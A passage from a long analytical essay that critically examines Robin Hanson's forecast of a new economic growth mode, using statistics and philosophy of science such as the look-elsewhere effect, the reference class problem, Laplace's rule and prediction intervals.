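That relation can still produce extreme forecasts, but economists would see the change coming. At Roodman's scale effect, the growth rate rises by about half with each doubling of output, so a hundredfold rise takes about twelve doublings, with many years of 8%, 12% and 18% growth on the way. A long stretch of ordinary growth is therefore strong evidence against a sudden change under the smooth account, but no evidence against one under Hanson's, in which every mode looks ordinary until near its end. World output has doubled about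 three times since 1960, so under the smooth account its growth rate should have more than tripled, but it fell. Someone who expects the old acceleration to resume needs to explain what will restore the feedback, which can't be learned from the growth record alone.

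## Finding a pattern first and testing it afterwards

Hanson's forecast requires that the growth modes are real and that the speed-ups between them are similar for some lasting reason. He noticed the similarity in the same estimates he used to build the model, and no earlier theory had led anyone to expect it, so it may be a coincidence. To judge how unlikely that coincidence would be, we need to know how many other patterns would have looked just as striking.

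The look-elsewhere effect is that a striking coincidence becomes more likely when there are more possible patterns to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the example of a study that Leslie Kish described in 1959. Researchers compared a large number of infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. They found a number of high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to appear even if no experience affected any trait. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is used, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty independent uses is 64%.

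### Predicting facts and accommodating them

A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if the author did not use it. Older writers counted a fact as predicted only if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed, but a long-known fact can still test a theory that was built without it. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed, replying that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar".

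Patrick Maher's thought experiment explains the appeal of Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin tosses and then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred results beforehand, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Only the second person gives us a reason to trust the last prediction, because they are more likely to have a reliable method we don't know about than to have made 99 lucky guesses. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. In this version, the person who watched first is about as credible as the one who predicted everything, since anyone can see the pattern in the results.

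Like the person who watched the tosses, Hanson saw the data before he proposed a pattern. The pattern's simplicity counts in its favour, as it does for Lange's alternating tosses. But Hanson has only three speed-ups, not 99 tosses, and seeing a coin land tails, heads, tails gives us no reason to expect heads next.

Data can support a hypothesis that was built from it. In an example from Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. The draws strongly support this conclusion because we already know that the tickets come from one urn with fixed contents. Hanson reasons the same way from past speed-ups in growth, but nobody knows whether they all came from one unchanging process.

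John Worrall calls this kind of support conditional. When a theorist uses facts to set a theory's adjustable numbers, those facts support the finished version only if something else supports the theory's core. If there is a typical speed-up factor, it is around 150, judging by the past speed-ups. But only the closeness of those speed-ups suggests that there is a typical factor, and Hanson's core assumption doesn't imply that they should be close. He assumed only that speed-ups come from a distribution that stays the same over time, which could be very wide.

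In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave another reason to prefer prediction. Measurements contain errors, and a curve that follows them too closely partly fits those errors, which is called overfitting. Someone who predicts the data without having used them cannot have overfitted them. Hanson's refit to the data before 1900 guards against overfitting, but it tested only how much output would grow in the twentieth century. That prediction follows from the fitted modes whether or not their speed-ups resemble one another.

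### Looking for a break without knowing the date

Economists face the same problem when they test whether growth changed at some point. Suppose we compare average growth before and after a certain date. The usual test statistic is roughly the difference between the two averages, divided by its standard error and then squared. If growth never changed and we chose the date before looking at the data, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If we instead try every date and report the largest statistic, it exceeds 3.84 much more often, so we need a higher threshold.

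The economist Donald Andrews published simulated values for such thresholds in 1993. He corrected them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003), replacing faulty values for tests of eight parameters at once and recalculating the others with ten times as many simulations. His recalculated 5% threshold for a single growth rate is 8.68 if the candidate dates exclude the first and last 15% of the series. Anatolyev and Kosenok calculated the same threshold without simulation in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (2009) and got 8.86. With either value, the two growth rates have to differ by about 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.0.

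The penalty grows with the range of dates we search. In Andrews's figures, the threshold is 5.65 if the break must lie in the middle tenth of the series and 9.71 if it can lie anywhere in the middle nine-tenths. The penalty would therefore be small if historians had already dated a turning point on other grounds and we tested only the decades they had named. It should be large for dates that come out of a fitted curve, as Hanson's 1730, 1903 and 2020 do.

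Hanson's paper contains no test of this kind, and running one would settle less than we might hope. A good test would surely reject a constant rate, but a smooth acceleration would also produce a large statistic at some date. If the effects of random shocks on output never fade, the series wanders, and it too can look like a few straight trends with breaks between them. Bruce Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, listed tests for distinguishing such a series from trends with breaks among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

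### How surprising are three similar speed-ups?

Hanson expresses each speed-up as a number of doublings. A mode that grows eight times as fast as the one before has a speed-up of three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The three past speed-ups in his preferred fit are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings, so the largest and smallest differ by only 0.7.

To judge how surprising that is, suppose that each speed-up could have been anywhere from 1 to 12 doublings (twofold to about four-thousandfold), with every number of doublings in that range equally likely. Let x be the observed spread divided by the width of this range, or 0.7/11 = 0.064. The chance that three random values lie at least this close together is 3x² − 2x³, or about 1.2%. If we leave out the growth of animal brains and count only farming and industry, there are two values and the chance is 2x − x², or about 12%.

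A chance of 1.2% would be more impressive if Hanson had named this quantity in advance. He could also have compared how long the modes lasted, how long the transitions took, how much population grew in each mode, or how large the economy was when each transition began. He did look at one other quantity, the number of times output doubled in each mode. If there were twenty independent regularities to notice, the chance that at least one would look this striking would be 21% with three values and 93% with two.

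Both the range and the number twenty are assumptions. If speed-ups could only have been between 4 and 9 doublings, the chance for a single regularity rises from 1.2% to 5% for three values and from 12% to 26% for two. With the original range but five regularities to notice instead of twenty, the chances are 6% for three values and 48% for two. Under all these assumptions, the similarity of the farming and industry speed-ups is weak evidence by itself, so most of the pattern's apparent strength as evidence comes from including brains.

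The result also depends on using the fitted 6.3-year doubling time for industry. With the observed 15 years, the speed-up from farming to industry is a factor of about 60, or 5.9 doublings, and the spread rises from 0.7 to 2.0 doublings. The chance of three values being this close rises to 9%, and of two values to 33%, before we allow for any other regularities.

We can also test the pattern on industry. Someone in 1700 who knew the two earlier speed-ups and expected a third like them would have forecast an economy that doubled every four to six years. They would have been right to expect a huge acceleration, but the forecast would have been 2.5 to 4 times too fast. Under the same assumptions as before, a speed-up picked at random would come at least as close to the earlier two about three times in ten. This is a mild success for the pattern, much less impressive than the close match in Hanson's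 table.

### How the forecast changed

Counting the patterns that Hanson could have found involves guesswork, but his successive forecasts show some of the choices that were open to him.

| Date | Forecast doubling time |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years |
| March 2000 | weeks |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | days |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008 | a week to a month |

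The first forecast apparently came from the plain sum of exponentials. The computer scientist Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quoted tables from a draft of March 2000, in which that model's speed-ups range from 1.9 to 7.3 doublings. Halving the observed 15 years 1.9 times gives four years, and halving it 7.3 times gives about five weeks, which matches the range Hanson had announced in 1998. He expected the change "within the next 50 years or so". In the same month he published an article that argued instead from the supply and demand for investment. Its abstract, in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, puts the change to fast growth roughly a century and a half away.

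By March 2000 the forecast doubling time had shortened to weeks, because Hanson now preferred the formula that allows gradual transitions and gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. The speed-ups in that draft were 3.4, 7.2 and 7.2 doublings, the first of them within prehistory, around 691,000 BC. *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) therefore claimed only that each of the last two modes grew over a hundred times faster than its predecessor. If the next speed-up matched the smallest of the three, the new economy would double about every seven months.

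Three weeks later, Hanson (2000) announced a revised version in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that replaced the oldest population figures and, for the first time in these announcements, counted animal brains as an earlier mode. With brains included, every mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In the table of May 2000, the transition from brains to hunting, with a value of 7.3, replaced the prehistoric transition and its awkward 3.4. Under the assumptions used above, the chance of three values as close as those in the March draft is about 28%, compared with 1.2% for those in May.

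The similarity of all three speed-ups, on which the "remarkably precise" estimate depends, appeared only after Hanson revised the data and extended the list of modes. This doesn't mean that he adjusted the data to get a tidier pattern. He had a good reason to replace the old figures, which all came from one article, and the change made the speed-ups for farming and industry less alike. Both were 7.2 in March, but in May they were 7.9 and 7.2.

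The change from weeks to days in December 2000 was mostly a change of wording, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days. The 2008 forecast is harder to explain. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Robin Hanson took an economy that doubles every 15 years or so, expected it to speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and concluded that it would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. His range is roughly what we get by starting from the unobserved 6.3-year doubling time instead, but the factor of 60 comes from comparing farming with the observed 15 years. Hanson's 2004 essay had kept the two versions separate, pairing a 15-year doubling time with a 60-fold speed-up and a six-year one with a 150-fold speed-up.

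All of these forecasts describe growth far faster than anything in the record, but they range from a week to four years. That factor of about 200 is larger than most of the speed-ups in Hanson's table. The narrow range of May 2000 reflects only the differences among three numbers in one version of the model, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Even the way the transitions look on a graph depends on the starting date chosen. Finney asked why earlier transitions seemed to level off in Hanson's graph while the next one shot straight up. Hanson answered in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that the graph measures time backwards from 2050 on a logarithmic scale and would look different with another starting date. His paper also plots growth rates against the size of the economy, which avoids this problem.

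### Other patterns in the same history

François Meyer found a different pattern in the same history, in the timing of upswings rather than the size of speed-ups. The four upswings on his 1947 list, which Roodman describes, are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years apart, so each interval is shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.4 or 2.5. This pattern is at least as neat as Hanson's. If it had continued, a fifth upswing would have come between about 2006 and 2022, but world output did not accelerate in those years.

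*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) found that population and economic output were both compatible with a curve that reaches infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. In 1994, Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer speculated about a new "information" pulse that would allow another tenfold rise in population. Hanson cites their idea as a forerunner of his own. Most of these researchers expected something dramatic in the twenty-first century, but they relied on much the same population estimates, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation.

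In 2006, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed major events in human history whose distance from a date around 2040 halves at each step. He then pointed out that the pattern might come from how people remember. We remember many recent events and only a few distant ones, so any list of milestones made from memory will become denser towards the present, whatever century it is written in.

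This explanation works better for Meyer's list than for Hanson's, because world population growth doesn't depend on what people remember. But surviving evidence, like memory, thins out with age. Hanson's series has only two estimates before 10,000 BC, so it could miss an acceleration that lasted 20,000 years and then faded, while a similar episode in the farming era would leave several points on the graph. We may see a single long hunting mode because the data are too sparse to show more than one.

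### A rule for the distances of the planets

In an older case from astronomy, later discoveries tested a pattern found in a short series. In 1766 Johann Titius proposed a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it famous. The rule starts with the series 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, in which each number after the 3 is double the one before. Adding 4 to each number and dividing the sum by 10 gives values close to the planets' distances in astronomical units, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

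| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | before the rule |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | before the rule |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | before the rule |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | before the rule |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | before the rule |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 | before the rule |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

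The rule fit six planets only by making an exception for Mercury, which breaks the doubling sequence, and leaving an empty place between Mars and Jupiter. It then predicted the distance of Uranus from the Sun to within about 2% and that of Ceres to within about 1%. These successes gave astronomers good reason to take the rule more seriously, and Hanson's pattern has not yet matched them. But Neptune turned out to be much closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

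The statistician I. J. Good tested Bode's law in 1969 by comparing the hypothesis that it reflected something real with the hypothesis that the planets' distances from the Sun were scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. The data strongly favoured the law. Bradley Efron objected in 1971 that this comparison was too easy, because the gaps between planets generally grow larger further from the Sun and a fair alternative should have that feature too. When he compared the law with random sequences whose gaps increase, the odds that it was real fell to about even.

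Efron's objection also applies to the coincidence calculation for Hanson's speed-ups. Drawing three numbers at random between 1 and 12 resembles Good's alternative, because it assumes that speed-ups could be almost anything if there is no law of growth modes. But the main rival to Hanson's account is smooth acceleration, which also gives similar speed-ups when the curve is cut into equal pieces. Compared with that rival, the similarity might not be surprising, and even the 1.2% figure would then overstate the evidence for modes.

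### How much did anyone know beforehand?

Hanson has a good reply to part of this criticism, because he didn't search history for turning points that made his numbers match. Historians already regarded farming and industry as the two great changes in economic life, and Carlo Cipolla's economic history of world population, which Hanson cites, described growth in these terms in 1967. Hanson's fit also puts the change to farming several thousand years after farming populations began to grow, as his account of transitions implies.

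This greatly reduces the number of patterns he could have chosen from. He couldn't move the start of farming by fifty thousand years, or replace industry with the invention of writing because it gave a better speed-up. But historians had said nothing about the size of the speed-ups, which the forecast depends on. They also hadn't singled out the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage of economic history, so the reply applies only to the weaker two-value coincidence, not the three-value one.

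In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson also tried to test his growth model against evidence he had not used to build it. He derived two claims about prehistory. The forager era should be a single growth mode, with no comparable revolution inside it, and the change from foraging to farming should have been about as smooth as the change from farming to industry. He therefore expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many archaeologists had instead proposed a sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago.

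He then cited archaeological evidence against that revolution. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that modern behaviour had roots in Africa some 300,000 years old. Newer work indicated that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. Excavations of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan found many artefacts typical of much later sites, which suggested that farming villages had developed gradually.

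The test was partly independent, because none of these findings had been used in the series of output estimates. It could also have counted against Hanson's list, since strong evidence of a revolution 50,000 years ago would have added a transition that the list lacks. But McBrearty and Brooks's argument was already famous when Hanson wrote the post, so only the spears and the settlement were new, and he discussed them after learning of the results.

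A bigger problem is that Hanson's prediction about farming, a smooth acceleration beginning 100,000 years ago, conflicts with the model he had published. In 2000 he described the change to farming as sharp and the change to industry as smooth. In that fit, world growth in 10,000 BC was only about 2% above the hunting rate of 0.0003% a year, and it did not reach twice that rate until about 7900 BC. The newer account has a rationale, since 95,000 years is about 0.4 of the hunting mode's doubling time, and the 300 years from 1600 to 1900 is a similar fraction, about 0.3, of farming's. But if archaeological evidence supports the newer account, it counts against the fit Hanson used to calculate the two-week forecast.

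The findings also concern tools and settlements, which are weak evidence of how fast population or output grew. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. This test was fairly severe for the claim that no sudden revolution interrupted the forager era, but not for the claim that growth comes in modes, because someone who believed in smooth acceleration throughout history would have made the same prediction. It didn't test whether the speed-ups were similar. To test that, archaeologists would need to estimate growth before and after farming in regions that adopted it independently, such as the Near East, China and Mexico, and check whether the speed-up in each was near 246-fold.

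## Which past events to count

Even if growth sped up by the same amount in every region that took up farming, archaeologists would have learned only about farming. To forecast another transition, Hanson has to decide which other past events to count alongside it. He chose changes that raised the growth rate of the whole world economy. Someone else could choose important inventions, or periods when one country suddenly prospered, and get a different forecast from the same history.

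Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Hájek explained in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), a single event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we use. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. The figure might be 25% for smokers her age and 5% for marathon runners her age. Both figures are correct, and she belongs to both classes. Narrowing the class to sixty-year-old smokers who run marathons may leave the insurer with only three records, too few for a reliable estimate.

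Hájek argued that the problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they still have to decide which facts to base the belief on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also traces the difficulty to this choice. Hájek proposed treating every probability as relative to a class, so that an event has no single true probability, but he conceded that this doesn't tell a forecaster which class to use. Hanson has the same problem as the insurer, because the class that most closely resembles the event he wants to forecast has only two or three members.

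### Choosing cases by how they turned out

Hanson counts a change only if it sped up the whole economy. Of the thousands of large changes in the history of the world economy, he writes, "only a handful are fundamental". The others either made little difference or would have happened at about the same time and on about the same scale anyway. Sectors often outgrow the economy around them, but almost all of them slow down as they run into its limits.

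This rule picks cases by their result, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. Suppose a historian lists every revolution and finds that bread prices rose before nearly all of them. The historian can't conclude from this list that rising bread prices usually lead to revolution, because it leaves out the price rises that weren't followed by one. A list of growth transitions similarly leaves out the occasions when a transition could have begun but didn't.

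Despite that omission, we can still use the list to estimate how often transitions happen, because the record includes the long quiet stretches, which we can count. The list is less reliable for estimating how large the next speed-up will be, because a rule that admits only large changes makes speed-ups look larger and more alike than they were. In Roodman's series, world output grew about 5.5 times as fast between 1000 and 1200 as in the twelve centuries before, but it then fell, so Hanson's list leaves out this speed-up.

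The list contains only successes, so it doesn't help us judge whether a particular new technology will start a growth mode. Hanson himself makes this point about other people's forecasts in his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, which discusses the idea that machines will improve their own intelligence, with each improvement making the next one easier. He replies that thousands of factors affect growth, so there could be millions of feedback loops of this kind. For example, denser cities produce more innovation, and innovation allows denser cities. Almost none of these loops has caused a jump in world growth, so we need strong additional reasons to expect one from any particular loop.

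In the same post, however, Hanson says that we already know what will cause the next transition if human-level AI arrives within a century or so. His candidate, from his 2004 essay, is an economy that can manufacture its own workers. This is also a feedback loop, with prior odds as poor as those of the loops he dismisses. He exempts it because a standard model of economic growth implies that such an economy could double every month or so. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't come from the list of past transitions.

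### Technologies that left the growth mode alone

To find out how often promising changes start a new growth mode, we need a class of changes selected for some reason other than having started one. General-purpose technologies are such a class. Economists define them as technologies that spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and make many further inventions possible. Electricity is a standard example. It let factory owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a central drive shaft, and it later made computers possible.

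In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey identify general purpose technologies by six characteristics, including a wide range of uses and the lack of any close substitute. They deliberately leave effects on economic growth out of the definition. If a technology qualified only by having a large effect on the economy, nobody could use the class to study how often such effects occur. Lasers meet all six conditions, and astronomers, hospitals and shops use them, but they caused no economic upheaval. Bekar and his colleagues think this is because lasers fitted easily into the existing economy.

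In a 2005 book, the same three economists listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Only four have a strong claim to have started one of Hanson's modes: the domestication of plants and of animals (farming), and the steam engine and the factory system (industry). Writing, iron and printing, also on the list, changed societies profoundly, but none of them began a new mode in either of Hanson's fits.

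The success rate is four out of 24, or 17%, but the four successes produced only two transitions. If we treat domestication as one event and steam-powered factories as another, the rate is two out of 22, or 9%. Some of the failures are also provisional, because eight of the technologies date from 1900 or later and the newest may not have had their full effect yet.

The share of general-purpose technologies that started a growth mode is much higher with a shorter list. Bekar and his colleagues describe a group of scholars who accept only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information technology. One of those three started a mode in Hanson's preferred fit. In his other fit, the 15-year mode takes over in 1903, while electricity was spreading, so electricity might also count as having started a mode. The share ranges from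 9% to 67%, depending on the list and the fit.

There is also no clear moment when a technology becomes a general-purpose technology. The electronic computer plainly became one between 1950 and 1990, but Bekar and his colleagues say that people can reasonably disagree about when. They prefer the longer list partly because they want to study how such technologies interact, which is a sensible reason for an economist but has nothing to do with forecasting growth.

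### Booms that faded

Periods of unusual prosperity are another class of events to consider. In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History*, Goldstone (2002) argued that economic historians had wrongly treated all growth before the Industrial Revolution, and outside the West, as slow or absent. He used the word efflorescence for a period when population and living standards both rose, cities grew and technology improved. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Republic in its golden age and Qing China. Song China, which had a flourishing commercial economy about a thousand years ago, is another natural candidate. None of these booms produced an industrial economy.

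In Goldstone's account, Britain differed from these earlier cases because its growth was based on engines that ran on fossil fuel, experimental science applied to production, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He thought this combination was unlikely to have developed anywhere else. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution was something of an accident, and a world economy of the same size could easily have existed without it. That would be a serious problem for any forecast that treats a transition as due after a certain amount of growth.

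A defender of Hanson's list could exclude these booms because they were regional and the forecast is about the world economy. But industry was regional at first too, so this test can't distinguish a boom from a transition while it is happening. Goldstone (2015) offers a better test in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* He says historians need to explain a sustained acceleration in income per head, driven by innovation across energy, materials, transport and the organisation of work. People living in Britain at the time could have seen how broad the changes were, but couldn't have known whether the acceleration would last.

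Growth figures alone would have misled observers at the time. Someone in 1200 with access to Roodman's series would have seen world output growing 5.5 times as fast as in the previous period. Someone in 1870 would have seen that output had grown fast enough since 1820 to double every 80 years, compared with every 280 years between 1400 and 1700, which is only 3.5 times as fast. By that measure, the observer in 1200 had better evidence of a new growth mode.

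A success rate is hard to calculate from these booms because nobody has a complete list of them. If Britain is the only success among five cases, the rate is 20%, but it would fall to 2% if historians identified fifty. Goldstone's abstract gives its three examples "among other cases", and societies that left few written records probably had booms we know nothing about.

### Going further back

We can also add events from before human history to the list, such as the origin of life about four billion years ago. In his blog post, Hanson adds a mode in which genomes doubled in size about every half billion years, before the faster growth of animal brains. He dates its start to about ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, so the evidence for its early part can't come from fossils.

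Counting this older mode makes Hanson's forecast much less precise. In his rounded figures, the speed-up from genomes to brains is about 17, while the later ones are 120, 250 and 67. If we divide today's 15-year doubling time by each of these numbers, the next economy doubles every eleven months, six weeks, three weeks or twelve weeks. In the post, Hanson forecasts a doubling every month or faster, which matches only the three-week figure. The longer list also combines growth in genomes, brains and economic output, and it isn't clear why a change from one quantity to another should tell us how fast an economy can grow.

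### Centuries or doublings

Forecasting when the next transition will come also requires counting the occasions on which one could have begun. The choice of unit for this count matters even more than the choice of events.

Laplace's rule is a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases. If something happened in s out of n trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The derivation starts by treating the unknown chance p as equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. We then weight each value of p by how probable it makes the record, which is proportional to p^s(1 − p)^(n − s). The weighted average of p is (s + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so it never gives a chance of exactly 0% or 100%. It assumes that p is the same in every trial and that the trials don't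 affect each other.

Two growth transitions, to farming and to industry, have occurred in the roughly 120 centuries since 10,000 BC. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another in the next century at (2 + 1)/(120 + 2), or about 2.5%.

Counting doublings of output instead raises the estimated chance of a transition within a century from 2.5% to roughly 30 or 40%, based on the same two events. The three human modes in Hanson's preferred fit span about 26 doublings, roughly nine of them under hunting. The plain frequency of transitions is 2/26, or about 8% per doubling, and Laplace's rule gives 3/28, or about 11%. At recent rates, the world economy would double four or five times in a century, so the chance of at least one transition in that time is 27–33% using the plain frequency and 35–41% using Laplace's rule.

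Counting centuries and counting doublings give different results because each relies on a different theory of what makes transitions happen. If we count centuries, we assume that a few million foragers were as likely to start a new growth mode in any given century as billions of people are now. If we count doublings, we assume that every doubling brings the same chance of a transition, whether it takes 230,000 years or 20. The length of the calendar unit matters little. If we count twelve millennia instead of 120 centuries, the rule gives 3/14, or 21% per millennium, which is still only about 2.4% per century.

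The starting date also affects the estimate. Starting the count in 10,000 BC, just before the first transition, is another way of selecting on the outcome. By Hanson's dates, hunters had already gone almost 20,000 centuries without a transition. Including those centuries lowers the chance of a transition in the next century from 2.5% to about 0.015%. If we count doublings instead of centuries, excluding the hunting era leaves only about 17 and raises the chance per doubling from 11% to 16%.

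History gives us good reason to reject one of these theories, that a transition was equally likely in every century. If that had been true since two million BC, the chance that both transitions would fall in the last 120 centuries would be about 1 in 28,000. Even if the hunting era had started only 200,000 years ago, the chance would be about 1 in 280. Transitions must have become more likely over time, perhaps because the economy was growing.

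Counting doublings is only one way to allow for this. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode might instead be proportional to the size of the economy. When an economy grows at a steady rate, each doubling produces as much output as all the growth before it. Each doubling would therefore bring twice as many chances as the last, and five more doublings would bring about thirty times as many as all previous growth. Another transition this century would then be almost certain, provided that growth continues and a faster mode exists.

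We could also use general-purpose technologies as the unit. With two successes in 22 cases, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 12.5% chance of starting a new mode. But seven technologies on the 2005 list date from the twentieth century. If another seven arrive in the next hundred years, the chance that at least one of them starts a mode is about 56%. A transition can therefore be likely even though any single technology will probably not cause one. This calculation implausibly assumes that lean production, a Japanese method of organising factories that is also on the list, had the same chance of transforming world growth as the steam engine.

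### Reference class tennis

With so many classes available, people can argue about the same event indefinitely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which concerns a coming "singularity". He usually uses the term to mean a runaway increase in machine intelligence. The blogger taw had dismissed the idea because, in taw's view, it belonged with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly all been wrong. Hanson placed it among the growth transitions, of which he then counted "perhaps four", and reached a very different conclusion. Yudkowsky called such exchanges "reference class tennis". A commenter in the same discussion blames selective search, in which people look for a class that supports their side.

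In this case, the two classes conflict less than they seem to, because Taw's consists of predictions and Hanson's consists of changes in growth. If fifty prophecies of a new world had all failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 2% chance of coming true. Those failures would be a good reason to distrust people who announce a new world, but they would be very weak evidence about how often growth changes. The transitions to farming and industry both happened, even though we know of nobody who forecast them.

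Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, thinks that the term "outside view" makes these arguments worse. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he reports that people use it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He thinks people then give these other methods credit that only reference class forecasting has earned. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method. He would call a comparison an analogy if it has only a few cases or the cases are only loosely similar.

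By this standard, the builder who looked up twenty earlier kitchens used a reference class, while Hanson's forecast is closer to an analogy. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay came to much the same view, writing that calling Hanson's argument an outside view overstated the strength of its reasoning, but still found the term useful for arguments that start from patterns instead of mechanisms. A second reviewer thought Kokotajlo had gone too far, since people misuse plenty of useful words, and preferred that they explain what they mean. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger advice.

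We can avoid much of the reference class tennis by trying several classes and reporting all the results. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* takes this approach to AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It includes an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson that uses only a few basic facts: how long people have tried to build such AI, how much they have invested in researchers and computation, and that they have not yet succeeded. Its central estimates of the chance that such AI will be developed are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Davidson made these estimates in 2021, so they don't account for progress since then. Kokotajlo cites Davidson's work as an example of using reference classes properly, with data to back them.

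We can do the same for a growth transition. We applied Laplace's rule to the transitions to farming and industry to get every estimate in the table except the last. The last row's estimate follows from the argument about the size of the economy.

| What counts as one chance | Chances so far | Estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| A century since two million BC | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| A century since 10,000 BC | 120 | 2.5% |
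| A doubling of output since two million BC | 26 | 35–41% |
| A doubling of output since 10,000 BC | 17 | 47–54% |
| A general-purpose technology | 22 | 56% |
| A fixed amount of output | not estimated | almost certain |

The first two estimates assume a constant chance of a transition per century, which is very hard to reconcile with the timing of past transitions. The other four are all above a third, but they aren't independent, because they all use the same two events and assume that growth or invention keeps creating new chances for a transition. If Goldstone is right that industry came from an unusual combination of circumstances in one country, that assumption is wrong and the true chance could be far lower than any of the four.

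## What two or three cases can show statistically

If the growth modes are real and Hanson's list contains the right precedents, he has three past speed-ups (two if animal brains don't count) for forecasting the size of the next one, and two completed human modes for forecasting its date. Standard statistical methods can handle samples this small, but they give very wide ranges and rest on assumptions that two or three cases are too few to test.

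### A range for the next speed-up

Hanson got his range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks by applying each past speed-up to industry's doubling time. Even if the next speed-up and the three earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next one falls within the range of the earlier three is only one half, because it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. With two earlier cases, the chance is one third.

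A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next observation with a stated probability, usually 95%. A speed-up multiplies the growth rate, so it makes sense to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, using Hanson's 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings. If values on that scale follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the past values, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of cases. The 1 under the square root allows for the scatter of the next value, and 1/n allows for error in the average. The factor t allows for error in s, which is hard to estimate from a few numbers. For a 95% interval, t is 1.96 in a very large sample, 4.30 with three cases and 12.7 with two. The interval therefore extends about 2.1 standard deviations on either side of the average for the builder's twenty kitchens, 5.0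 for three growth transitions and 15.6 for two.

Hanson's three values average 7.47 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The interval runs from 5.6 to 9.3 doublings, or a speed-up of 48 to 650 times. Industry's fitted doubling time is 6.3 years, so the new economy would double every 3.5 days to 7 weeks. This range is far wider than Hanson's, but even its slow end would be much faster growth than any in history.

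Other versions of the same data give much wider intervals.

| Past speed-ups, in doublings | 95% interval for the next speed-up | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 (preferred fit) | 48 to 650 | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| 7.3, 7.9, 5.9 (industry at the observed 15 years) | 4 to 4,500 | 29 hours to 4 years |
| 7.9, 7.2 (farming and industry only) | 0.9 to 39,000 | 85 minutes to 7 years |
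| 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 (plain sum of exponentials) | 1/32 to 48,000 | 3 hours to 480 years |

With only the two human transitions, the interval runs from no speed-up to an economy that doubles in under two hours. A speed-up below 1 would not count as a growth transition, so the sample gives no useful lower limit for the forecast. The plain sum of exponentials has the most cases, but its interval is too wide to be useful because its speed-ups differ so much from one another.

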